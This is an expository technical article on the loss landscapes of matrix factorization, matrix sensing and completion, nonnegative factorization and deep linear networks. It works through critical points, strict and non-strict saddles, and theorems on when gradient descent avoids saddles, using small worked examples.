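# Fully characterized loss landscapes in matrix factorization and linear networks, and what they predict about training

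## Critical points, saddles and what a landscape theorem says

A machine-learning model has adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model fits its data. The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. With two weights, the surface lies over a plane and is easy to draw. A large neural network has billions of weights, and nobody has mapped its landscape. Engineers start from a random point and follow the slope downhill, and the result usually works.

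For a small family of problems, mathematicians have found every critical point of the loss (every point where the surface is level) and worked out whether it is a global minimum, a local minimum that is not global, or a saddle. The family includes matrix factorization (writing a matrix as a product of others), deep linear networks (neural networks whose layers only multiply by a matrix), phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs) and tensor decomposition (a relative of factorization for arrays with three or more indices). These problems are all much simpler than a language model, but they let researchers compare the path that training takes with a fully known landscape and see how much of the path the landscape predicts.

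### Slope and curvature

The gradient at a point lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a smooth curve that can be analyzed with calculus. Cohen and Razin (2024) work in this limit in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* and note that many of its results extend to finite steps with some extra work.

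A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. To sort critical points one turns to the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends up and negative where it bends down. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, give the standard test. If every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, it is a strict saddle, and the second derivatives reveal a way down. (Local maxima fall under this heading too, since nobody who is minimizing needs to tell them apart.)

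If the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, x³ and x⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, but x⁴ has its global minimum there, while x³ keeps decreasing to the left. For x³, this point is a non-strict saddle, meaning that the function decreases in some direction but the second derivatives don't show it.

A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. A spurious local minimum has no lower loss nearby but is not global, so a method that only looks at the local slope can get stuck there permanently. Chi and colleagues call a landscape benign when every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle. Landscape theorems typically state that a specific problem meets both conditions, or only the first.

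### Two weights and one target

The smallest interesting case is a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, use as their opening example. The network multiplies its input by v and then by w. With input 1 and target 1, the loss is

L(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

A network with a single weight z would have the loss ½(1 − z)², a parabola with one level point, at the bottom. Splitting z into a product adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes the landscape. The two slopes are now

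∂L/∂v = −(1 − vw)w and ∂L/∂w = −(1 − vw)v.

Both partial derivatives are zero when vw = 1. For any other value of vw, their common factor is nonzero, so both derivatives are zero only if v = w = 0. The critical points are therefore the two branches of the hyperbola vw = 1, where the loss is 0, and the origin, where the loss is ½.

The Hessian has rows (w², 2vw − 1) and (2vw − 1, v²). At the origin these become (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalue −1 along the line v = w and +1 along the line v = −w, so the origin is a strict saddle. Moving from there to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.490, and moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.510. On the curve vw = 1 the eigenvalues are 0 and v² + w², so the valley floor is flat along its length and curved across it. The curvature across it increases away from the middle, from 2 at (1, 1) to 4.25 at (2, ½). There are no other critical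 points, so this landscape is benign.

So far this is the map. Where training ends up on it depends on something the list of critical points does not contain. Under gradient flow the weights obey dv/dt = w(1 − vw) and dw/dt = v(1 − vw), so v² and w² both change at the rate 2vw(1 − vw), and the difference v² − w² never changes at all. Every path is confined to its own hyperbola. Write c for the value of v² − w² at the start. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, combine this with vw = 1 and solve for the endpoint, which for the present target gives

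v² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)), w = 1/v.

The formula doesn't determine the sign, but the initial value of v + w does. This sum grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it can never cross zero. Training therefore ends on the positive branch if v + w starts positive and on the negative branch if it starts negative. If v + w starts at exactly zero, training converges to the saddle.

| Start (v, w) | v² − w² | End of gradient flow | Final loss |
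|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.2) | 0.05 | (1.013, 0.988) | 0 |
| (1.936, 0) | 3.75 | (2, 0.5) | 0 |
| (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.08 | (−0.980, −1.020) | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | ½ |

Starting points near the origin have c close to zero, whatever their direction, so training from them ends near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). This begins to explain why small initialization, which starts all weights close to zero, gives orderly results.

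Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. One step of size η multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²(1 − vw)². With η = 0.1, the start (1.936, 0) ends at about (1.986, 0.504), close to the flow's endpoint of (2, 0.5). Except from a negligible set of starting points, gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the step size times the curvature there is below 2. With a step size above 0.47, it therefore cannot settle at (2, 0.5) and has to finish elsewhere on the curve or diverge.

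Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact step size at which convergence fails for this loss. For the starting point (1.936, 0), their formula gives about 0.87. At that step size the outcome is chaotic, because every neighbourhood of the starting point contains some points that lead to minima arbitrarily far out along the curve and others that lead to the saddle. The prediction from v² − w² holds only for small steps.

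The problems ahead replace v and w with matrices. Any matrix acts by rotating (or reflecting) its input, stretching it by certain factors along perpendicular axes, and rotating again. The stretch factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1. A mode is one of these stretch directions of the target matrix, and its strength is the corresponding singular value. The two-weight problem has a single mode of strength 1. The conservation law also extends to matrices. Cohen and Razin prove that for neighbouring layers W₁ and W₂ of a linear network, the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant under gradient flow. For one-by-one matrices, this is w² − v².

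### Why a random start misses the saddle

In the two-weight example only the line v = −w leads to the saddle, and a random point has no chance of lying exactly on a given line. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that this is general. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is twice continuously differentiable, and its gradient is Lipschitz with some constant L, meaning that between any two points the gradient changes by at most L times the distance. This caps the curvature everywhere at L.
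- The step size is constant and smaller than 1/L.
- The starting point comes from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.

Gradient descent then converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. It uses no added noise and never computes a second derivative.

The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map g that sends each point to the next, so critical points are those that g leaves in place. Near a critical point, each step multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is negative. At the origin of the two-weight loss, with η = 0.1, the part of the displacement along v = −w shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and the part along v = w grows by a factor of 1.1. If the linear approximation held for 100 steps, the first part would shrink to about 0.00003 of its original size and the second would grow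 nearly 14,000-fold. A point can therefore stay near the saddle forever only if its displacement has essentially no component in the growing direction.

The stable manifold theorem, a classical result on dynamical systems, shows that the points that never leave a small neighbourhood of a saddle on a curved surface lie on a sheet of lower dimension, which has zero volume.

That covers starting points near the saddle. A distant start that converges to the saddle must eventually enter the neighbourhood and stay there, so g takes it onto the thin sheet after some finite number of steps. Because the step size is below 1/L, g is smoothly invertible, and its inverse maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The starts that reach the sheet after any given number of steps therefore have zero volume, and so does the union of these countably many sets.

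The 2016 theorem does not strictly cover the two-weight loss. The Hessian of that loss contains v² and w², which grow without limit, so no constant L bounds it. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, pointed out that even cubic polynomials fail the condition, and showed that the bound only needs to hold on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves. They also removed the requirement that the saddles be countable. The original argument dealt with saddles one at a time, but matrix problems have continuous families of them, because rotating the hidden units leaves the product unchanged. Panageas and Piliouras covered such a family with countably many neighbourhoods and applied the argument to those. The two groups then jointly extended the result to related methods, such as coordinate descent and mirror descent, in Lee, Simchowitz and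 colleagues (2017), *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*.

The current form of the result, in Musat and Boumal (2025), *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, needs no Lipschitz condition. For any twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every constant step size, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has zero volume. The qualifier "almost every" is necessary, as they show with a smooth loss that looks like ½(x² − y²) near the origin and like ½(x² + y²) far away. With a step size of exactly 1, every far-away point jumps onto the saddle in one step, but any slight change to the step size prevents this.

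Practitioners often shrink the step size during training. The classical argument then fails because the growth factor 1 − ηλ approaches 1. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, proved saddle avoidance for such schedules too, provided the step sizes are set in advance and do not shrink too quickly.

This guarantee does not extend to non-strict saddles. On x³, gradient descent with a small step size converges slowly to x = 0 from any start slightly to the right of zero, even though the function is lower for x < 0. This happens for a whole interval of starts, so its probability is not zero. This is why "benign" also requires every saddle to be strict. If a theorem excludes spurious minima but allows non-strict saddles, this argument does not rule out that training converges to a bad point.

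### Four questions for every landscape

Even a fully benign landscape combined with saddle avoidance gives only a specific kind of guarantee, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each problem.

**Does training reach the lowest loss?** If the landscape is benign and the weights converge to some point, that point is almost surely a global minimum. But a benign landscape doesn't by itself guarantee that the weights converge. Lee and colleagues (2016) note that their theorem holds trivially when the iterates have no limit. For polynomial losses, the weights converge if they stay bounded and the steps are small enough.

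The result that training converges to a saddle with probability zero concerns the limit of infinite time, and doesn't bound how long training can stay near one. In the two-weight problem, gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) brings vw up to 0.9 in about 1.6 units of time. From (0.500001, −0.5), a millionth off the line that leads to the saddle, it takes about 15.5, and for most of that time the loss stays almost exactly at ½. Someone watching the loss curve would conclude that training had finished. With many saddles in a row, the delay can be much longer, up to a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem.

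**In what order does the model learn the parts of the task?** The order depends on the path training takes. A single target number has only one part, but a target matrix can have several modes, and the loss landscape then has saddles where the model has fitted only some of them. The path determines whether training passes close to those saddles, and in what sequence.

With two weights, gradient flow reaches a solution with the same v² − w² as its starting point. Which solution it reaches doesn't affect the predictions, because every point on vw = 1 computes the same function. But when the data leave part of the answer undetermined, as when filling in a half-empty matrix, solutions with zero loss can differ in everything the data did not cover.

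## Splitting a matrix into two factors

The network in the previous section had a single number to fit. With several inputs, k hidden units and several outputs, its two weights become two matrices: W₁ from the inputs to the hidden units, and W₂ from the hidden units to the outputs. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Least-squares training then minimizes, up to a constant,

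L(W₁, W₂) = ½‖M − W₂W₁‖²,

where the target M holds the average product of each output with each input, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The rank of W₂W₁ cannot exceed k, so a network with few hidden units may only be able to approximate M.

### Critical points keep some modes and drop the others

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, classified every critical point of this problem. They made three assumptions:

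- No input is a linear combination of the others.
- The hidden layer is no wider than the input and output layers.
- The best linear predictions of the outputs vary in every output direction, and by a different amount in each.

In the setting above, the third assumption means that M has full rank and its modes all have different strengths. Random data satisfy this with probability 1. By the theorem, W₂W₁ reproduces some modes of M exactly at every critical point and omits the rest. A critical point that keeps the k strongest modes is a global minimum, and any other critical point is a saddle.

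The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Write E = W₂W₁ − M for the error. The gradient is zero when

W₂ᵀE = 0 and EW₁ᵀ = 0.

By the first equation, the error is perpendicular to everything W₂ can output. So W₂W₁ is the best approximation to M within those output directions, which means W₂W₁ = PM, where P is the projection onto them. Multiplying the second equation on the right by W₂ᵀ and substituting PM gives

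PMMᵀP = MMᵀP.

The left side is symmetric, so the right side is too, which gives MMᵀP = PMMᵀ. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of MMᵀ are the singular directions of M, and their eigenvalues are the squared strengths. If the strengths all differ, P must be the projection onto a subset of these directions. At a critical point, each mode is therefore either fully learned or left out, and the loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the modes left out.

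For example, M = diag(3, 1) has two modes, so there are four subsets of them. The table also gives the most negative curvature at each saddle, for the version of the saddle where the two factors have equal size.

| Strengths kept | Loss | One hidden unit | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | saddle, curvature −3 | saddle, curvature −3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | saddle, curvature −2 | saddle, curvature −3 |
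| 3 | 0.5 | global minimum | saddle, curvature −1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | out of reach | global minimum |

In the second row, the network has used its only hidden unit on the weaker mode, but it can start learning the stronger mode without first unlearning the weaker one. At this point W₂ is the column (0, 1) and W₁ is the row (0, 1). Changing both to (t, 1) gives a loss of 4.5 − 2t² + ½t⁴, which falls from 4.5 at t = 0 to about 4.48 at t = 0.1.

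Baldi and Hornik's general proof rotates the kept direction by an angle θ towards the stronger mode, using the best W₁ at each angle. In this example, the loss is 4.5 − 4 sin²θ, which keeps falling until it reaches 0.5 at 90 degrees. The same rotation works whenever a critical point keeps a weaker mode and drops a stronger one. If a hidden unit is idle, it can start to fit a missing mode. One of these two moves is available at every critical point except the global minima.

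The number of saddles can be large. With ten modes and five hidden units, 638 subsets of the modes have at most five members, and all but one correspond to saddles. Baldi (1988), in a companion paper on algorithms, warned that the many saddles could slow gradient descent, and that those with lower loss are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them. The example with two hidden units fits the second point, since its saddles at losses 5, 4.5 and 0.5 have four, two and one independent directions of negative curvature.

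### How sharp the saddles are

Each row of the table stands for infinitely many points. For any invertible matrix C, the factors W₂C and C⁻¹W₁ have the same product as W₂ and W₁, and therefore the same loss. *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Valavi, Liu and Ramadge, 2020) computed the curvature along these families. Every saddle is strict, but the most negative curvature can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the one-unit example, replacing the factors (0, 1) and (0, 1) with (0, 10) and (0, 0.1) keeps the product and the loss the same but shrinks the most negative curvature from −2 to about −0.08. A network that came close to the second point would take far longer to leave than one that came close to the first.

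Gradient flow limits the problem because it conserves W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. If this matrix starts at zero, as it nearly does with small initialization, training can only reach saddles where the matrix is also zero. Valavi and colleagues found simple formulas for the most negative curvature at those saddles. If every hidden unit is in use and some stronger mode is missing, it is minus the gap between the strongest missing mode and the weakest kept one. With an idle unit, it is minus the strength of the strongest missing mode. Even these saddles can be nearly flat when two modes have similar strengths. For diag(3, 2.9) and one hidden unit, the most negative curvature at the saddle that keeps the 2.9 mode is only −0.1.

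### The link to principal component analysis

A linear autoencoder is a linear network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer. For this network, the theorem implies that the only minimum, up to the choice of C, is the projection onto the k directions in which the data vary most. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, computes the same projection. Data with variances of 9 and 1 along two axes give the same four losses as diag(3, 1).

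The individual hidden units need not correspond to individual principal components, because C can mix them. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end with a random-looking C, and suggested that this was why earlier experimenters had not noticed the connection. They also pointed out that standard eigenvector routines solve this problem faster than gradient descent. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding training, but hardly at all for computing principal components. Baldi and Hornik added that the main features remain with more hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, took up this claim as "the 1989 conjecture", which the next section covers.

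### Matrices known only through measurements

Often only some of the matrix's entries are known. A film service, for example, has only the ratings its customers have given. Low rank makes it possible to fill in the missing entries. If a 2×2 matrix of rank one has first row (2, 4) and its second row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6.

In matrix sensing, there is an unknown matrix M* of rank r and a list of known matrices A₁, …, Aₘ. Each measurement multiplies M* entry by entry with one Aᵢ and adds up the results. Matrix completion is the special case where every Aᵢ has a single nonzero entry, so that each measurement reveals one entry of M*. Write 𝒜(X) for the list of measurements of a matrix X. In the simplest version M* is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so it equals U\*U\*ᵀ for some matrix U\* with r columns, and training minimizes

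f(U) = ½‖𝒜(UUᵀ − M*)‖².

Whether this landscape resembles the fully observed one depends on how well the measurements preserve size. The restricted isometry constant δ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(X)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²

holds for every X of rank at most 2r, after rescaling the measurements if necessary. The rank is 2r because the difference between two matrices of rank r can have rank 2r. At δ = 0, the measurements reproduce every distance between candidates exactly, and the landscape is the same as with full observation.

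If the Aᵢ have independent Gaussian entries, a constant multiple of (d₁ + d₂)r measurements of a d₁ × d₂ matrix is enough to bring δ down to 1/20. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix of rank 5, (d₁ + d₂)r is 10,000, compared with the matrix's million entries.

### One proof for several problems

Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, showed that a single descent direction is enough to handle sensing, completion and a variant in which some entries are corrupted. The correct factor U\* is only defined up to a rotation, so take the rotated copy that lies closest to the current U, and let Δ be the difference between U and that copy. At any critical point, the second derivative of f along Δ equals

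‖𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)‖² − 3‖𝒜(UUᵀ − M*)‖².

Combining this with the inequality ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖UUᵀ − M*‖² shows that, with full observation, the second derivative is at most (2 − 3)‖UUᵀ − M*‖², which is negative unless UUᵀ = M*. So at every wrong critical point, the loss curves downward along the straight line to the nearest correct factor.

For M* = diag(3, 1) and two columns, the point that has only the weaker mode is missing the stronger one, so ΔΔᵀ = diag(3, 0) and the formula gives 9 − 27 = −18.

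Incomplete measurements multiply each term by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The worst case is 2(1 + δ) − 3(1 − δ) = −(1 − 5δ). This is negative when δ is below 1/5, so the landscape is benign for those values of δ.

When M* is not symmetric, its two factors differ, and one can grow while the other shrinks without changing their product. Ge and colleagues stack the two factors into one tall matrix, which makes the problem symmetric. They also add the penalty ⅛‖W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ‖² to the loss so that the argument for the symmetric case still applies. This penalty pushes the factors towards balance, whereas small initialization only starts them near it.

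In practice, people often leave such penalties out and training still works. In *Convexity in Disguise*, Cui and Xu (2026) offer an explanation for a broad class of low-rank problems. They construct a regularizer that leaves every update of the algorithm unchanged but makes the equivalent problem strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero) near the solution. The result holds only near the solution, so it complements the global theorems but can't replace them.

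Matrix completion is harder because it has no useful restricted isometry constant. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, and if that entry is unobserved, all its measurements are zero. The theorem therefore assumes that M* is incoherent, meaning that no row or column has an outsized share of its singular directions. The objective also includes a penalty on rows of U with large norm, which keeps the critical points in the region where the measurements preserve size.

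For a symmetric d × d matrix, Ge and colleagues then prove that the landscape is benign with high probability if each entry is observed with probability at least a constant times

μ³r⁴κ⁴ log d / d.

Here μ measures incoherence (1 is best) and κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the r-th. For fixed μ, r and κ, the number of entries needed grows like d log d, which is a share of all d² entries that shrinks toward zero as d grows. But the expression contains high powers, so it can be very large at moderate d. With μ = 1, r = 5, κ = 2 and d = 1000, it comes to about 69. The share of entries observed can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size unless the unspecified constant is tiny. The theorem explains why a small share of the entries can be enough to complete a very large matrix, but it doesn't predict how many ratings a real system needs.

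These results can also bound how long training takes, unlike the saddle-avoidance theorems. *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2016) divides the whole space of factors for the symmetric problem into three regions. Near the saddles the loss has negative curvature, near the minima it curves upward along the directions that matter, and everywhere else its gradient is large. Given quantitative bounds on the curvature and gradient, a method that avoids saddles efficiently, such as gradient descent with a little added noise, finds the matrix in polynomial time from any starting point.

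### The threshold at one half

The bound of 1/5 comes from a worst-case calculation, so it was natural to ask how far it could be pushed. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, found an obstacle at δ = 1/2. In their example the true matrix is diag(1, 0), and three measurements lead to the loss

f(x₁, x₂) = 2(x₁² − 1)² + 8x₁²x₂² − 2x₂² + 2x₂⁴.

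The solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with loss 0. At (0, 1/√2), the loss is 3/2, the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. The three measurements determine a symmetric 2×2 matrix, so solving three linear equations would recover it. Yet stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on randomly chosen parts of the loss) failed in about 12% of 100,000 runs from random starts.

This point is a non-strict saddle, although the paper describes it as a spurious local minimum. Along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁², the loss is 3/2 − 6x₁⁴, which decreases as x₁ moves away from 0. The decrease is very small at first, only 0.0006 at x₁ = 0.1. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and some of the failed runs would probably have escaped the saddle with more. The example still rules out a benign landscape at δ = 1/2.

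Spurious minima also exist. Zhang and colleagues proved that for almost any choice of a true rank-one matrix and a wrong answer, some set of measurements with δ below 1 makes the wrong answer a strict local minimum. Stochastic gradient descent succeeded every time on one instance built to have such minima, but failed in 59 of 1,000 runs on another.

In *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019) settled the rank-one case, showing that the landscape is always benign when δ < 1/2 and that counterexamples exist when δ ≥ 1/2. For a given true matrix and wrong answer, they looked for the smallest δ at which some set of measurements could make the wrong answer look like a minimum. They showed that this search over all possible measurements is a convex problem. For rank one, they found a closed-form lower bound on this δ, and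 minimizing the bound over all wrong answers gave exactly 1/2.

A good starting point can guarantee recovery even if the landscape has spurious local minima. If δ is at least 0.787 and the initial loss is below (1 − δ)² times the loss at the origin, any method that never increases the loss and converges to a point without negative curvature recovers the matrix. At δ = 0.9, this threshold is 1% of the loss at the origin.

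Another option is to search over the matrix itself, with a penalty that favours low rank. This makes the problem convex, and the known counterexample appears only at δ = 1/√2, about 0.71. But the search has d² variables, compared with dr in the factored version, and Zhang and colleagues note that people seldom use it once d reaches the thousands.

Requiring δ to be at most one half means that the measurements can stretch one low-rank matrix at most three times as much as another, in squared size. According to the 2018 paper, fixed measurement schemes in real applications usually have ratios between 100 and 10,000, which puts δ at 0.98 or higher. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most practical successes of factorization, and restricted isometry can't explain them.

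### Extra columns, noise and lopsided measurements

Usually nobody knows the true rank r* in advance, so it is tempting to give U more columns than necessary. In the diag(3, 1) table, a spare hidden unit made the saddle at 4.5 steeper and turned the one at 0.5 into a point with a way down. Something similar happens with incomplete measurements. With r columns, the landscape is benign if

r/r* > (δ/(1 − δ))²,

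a bound that Zhang (2026), in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima*, cites from earlier work. With r = r*, this gives the threshold of one half again, now for any rank. At δ = 0.6 the factor needs more than 2.25 times the true number of columns, at 0.75 more than 9 times, and at 0.9 more than 81 times.

However, the δ in this formula has to cover all matrices of rank up to r + r*, so adding columns can increase it. *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) confirms that a restricted isometry condition at any lower rank does not, in general, rule out spurious minima. Measurements that are sufficient for the exact number of columns may therefore fail with a few more.

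The same paper also treats noisy measurements, adding a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which in factored form is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With noise, the theorem guarantees that every critical point without negative curvature is an accurate estimate of M*, though not an exact recovery. If the penalty is matched to the noise level, the error is within a constant factor of the smallest statistically achievable error, and extra columns do not increase it.

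In many applications, each measurement matrix has rank one. The upper bound in the isometry condition then fails, because a low-rank matrix aligned with one of the measurement matrices produces a very large measurement. McRae (2026), in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements*, proved that this bound only needs to hold for matrices tangent to the true one, roughly those that result from small changes to its factors. For random rank-one measurements, this weaker condition gives a benign landscape with close to the smallest possible number of measurements.

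### What breaks the guarantee

All of this assumes squared error and unrestricted weights. With absolute error, which is used because it is less sensitive to a few corrupted entries, spurious minima can appear even when the whole matrix is observed. Josz and Lai (2022) proved in *Nonsmooth rank-one matrix factorization landscape* that rank-one factorization in this setting has no spurious minima if and only if none or all of the target's entries are zero. The smallest target that produces one is the column (0, 1), with loss |x₁y| + |x₂y − 1|. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, y = 0, the loss is 1. Increasing y slightly raises the first entry's error by twice as much as it lowers the second's, and no other small change lowers the loss either. Under squared error this point is not a minimum, because a small increase in y raises the first entry's error only quadratically in y but lowers the second's linearly.

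The other, even more common restriction is that the factors be nonnegative. Clustering and image analysis often require this, because a point can't belong to a cluster by a negative amount. Zhang showed that the landscape is still benign for a fully observed matrix of rank one, but that this fails for any δ above zero, no matter how many columns one adds.

A two-variable case of his construction shows how the constraint can create a local minimum. The true matrix is again diag(1, 0), with solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the constraint excludes the second. For one choice of measurements with δ ≈ 0.43, below the threshold of one half, the loss at (0, 0.5) is about 0.469. Moving to (−0.1, 0.5), towards the excluded solution, lowers it to 0.437, and moving to (0.1, 0.5) raises it to 0.487. The constraint therefore makes (0, 0.5) a strict local minimum, whereas unconstrained training would move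 towards (−1, 0) and recover the true matrix exactly.

In the same family with δ ≈ 0.017, the trap moves to (0, 0.1) and is still a strict minimum, but a much smaller one. From there, the loss starts to fall again once x₁ has increased by about 0.001, compared with about 0.17 in the first case. So the theorem removes the guarantee for every δ above zero, but it doesn't imply that training will often fail when δ is small.

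When the true rank is above one, nonnegative factorization can have spurious minima even if every entry is observed. One example is the 4×4 matrix of inner products for three identical points in one cluster and a single point in another, factored with two nonnegative columns. One spurious minimum spreads the three points evenly over both columns and gives the fourth point a row of zeros. To lower the loss, that row would have to become something like (s, −s), which is perpendicular to the other three rows, but the constraint forbids negative entries. Any other nonnegative row overlaps with those three and raises the loss.

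The trap depends on the large cluster having more members than there are columns. It doesn't come from computational difficulty, since the correct clusters are obvious on inspection. Zhang suggests that clustering methods that work well in practice may do so because of extra conditions, such as a fixed total size for the factor, that keep the weights from collapsing in this way.

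## Deep linear networks with and without weight decay

Extra layers still give a linear network nothing new to compute, but they change the landscape again. With N layers and the same uncorrelated inputs as before, the loss is

L(W₁, …, W_N) = ½‖M − W_N⋯W₁‖²,

and the rank of the product cannot exceed k, which now stands for the width of the narrowest layer.

In 2016 Kawaguchi settled the 1989 conjecture, using Baldi and Hornik's assumptions about the data but allowing hidden layers of any width. Under these assumptions, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. Kawaguchi also showed that all the saddles are strict with two layers but some are not with three or more, so the deeper networks meet only the first of the two conditions for a benign landscape.

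### The origin becomes flat

The smallest example is a chain of three weights a, b and c, with input 1 and target 1. Its loss is

½(1 − abc)² = ½ − abc + ½(abc)².

Close to the origin, the largest non-constant term in the loss is abc. It is cubic, so every second derivative is zero at the origin. In the two-weight network the corresponding term was vw, which gave the curvature of −1 along the line v = w. With matrices too, every non-constant term in the loss of an N-layer network contains a product of at least N weights, so the Hessian at the origin is zero when there are three or more layers.

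Moving to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) still lowers the loss, but only from 0.5 to 0.499, whereas the same move with two weights lowered it to 0.490. With five weights, the loss would fall only to 0.49999.

The chain's three slopes are −(1 − abc) times bc, ac and ab, so they all vanish if abc = 1 or if at least two of the weights are zero. The first condition gives the global minima and the second gives the three coordinate axes. At a point (a, 0, 0) on the first axis, the curvatures are 0, a and −a, so every point on the axes except the origin is a strict saddle.

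The saddle-avoidance theorems don't cover the origin, but in this small network the conservation laws show that gradient flow from a random start avoids it too. The flow keeps a² − b² and b² − c² constant, so it can converge to the origin only if the three weights start with exactly equal absolute values, which has probability zero for a random start. From (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), it does converge there, ever more slowly.

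### Telling flat saddles from strict ones

*The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2024) classifies all the critical points under Kawaguchi's assumptions. As with two layers, every critical point keeps some modes of M and omits the rest. Those that keep the k strongest modes are the global minima, and those that keep a weaker mode while omitting a stronger one are strict saddles. If the product W_N⋯W₁ keeps only the r strongest modes, with r below k, the point is always a saddle, but whether it is strict depends on the individual layer matrices.

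To decide, take any two layers, W_i and W_j with i > j. The other layers fall into two blocks:

- The inner block is the product of the layers between them, W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1}, or the identity matrix if the two are neighbours.
- The outer block joins the layers on either side through the target: W_{j−1}⋯W₁MᵀW_N⋯W_{i+1}.

Both blocks always have rank at least r. The saddle is non-strict if and only if, for every choice of two layers, at least one of the blocks has rank exactly r.

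The rule makes sense given how small changes can add a missing mode. A second derivative captures the joint effect of changing two layers at once. Such a change can add the mode only if the first changed layer feeds it into an unused direction, the layers in between carry it along a spare direction, and the second changed layer picks it up. The layers outside the pair must also transmit it. A block of rank r can carry only the learned modes. If every pair of layers runs into such a block, the network can add a mode only by changing three or more layers together, which second derivatives don't capture.

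Take M = diag(3, 1) again, now with two units in every hidden layer.

| Strengths kept | Loss | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
| 1 | 4.5 | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| 3 | 0.5 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | global minimum | global minimum |

A saddle at loss 0.5 can be strict or non-strict. It is strict when W₁ = diag(3, 0), W₂ is the identity and W₃ = diag(1, 0). The middle layer already passes the second mode, so changing the diagonal zeros in W₁ and W₃ to t is enough to start learning it. The loss becomes ½(1 − t²)², which is 0.490 at t = 0.1. The saddle is non-strict when all three layers equal diag(∛3, 0). The network computes the same function, but all three layers block the second mode. Changing the three diagonal zeros to t gives a loss of ½(1 − t³)², which is 0.499 at t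 = 0.1.

In the earlier example with ten modes and five hidden units, 637 subsets of modes corresponded to saddles. In a deeper network with the same bottleneck, only five of those subsets allow non-strict (flat) saddles, namely those that keep the k strongest modes, for k from 0 to 4.

Unfortunately, small initialization leads to exactly these saddles. If the conserved matrices W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ all start at zero (a balanced start), then all the layers have the same rank at any saddle that training approaches, as in the second version above. Achour and colleagues conclude that, from a balanced start, every saddle training approaches that keeps the strongest modes is non-strict. They also cite a theorem by Bah and colleagues (2022) that gradient flow from almost every start ends at a global minimum or a non-strict saddle. The theorem doesn't rule out ending at a non-strict saddle.

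Du and Hu (2019), however, proved that gradient descent from ordinary random weights finds a global minimum in polynomial time if the hidden layers are wide enough, with the required width growing with the number of layers. Their proof shows that the product of all layers above the first keeps full rank throughout training. By the classification, any saddle with this property is strict, so this kind of training never reaches a flat one.

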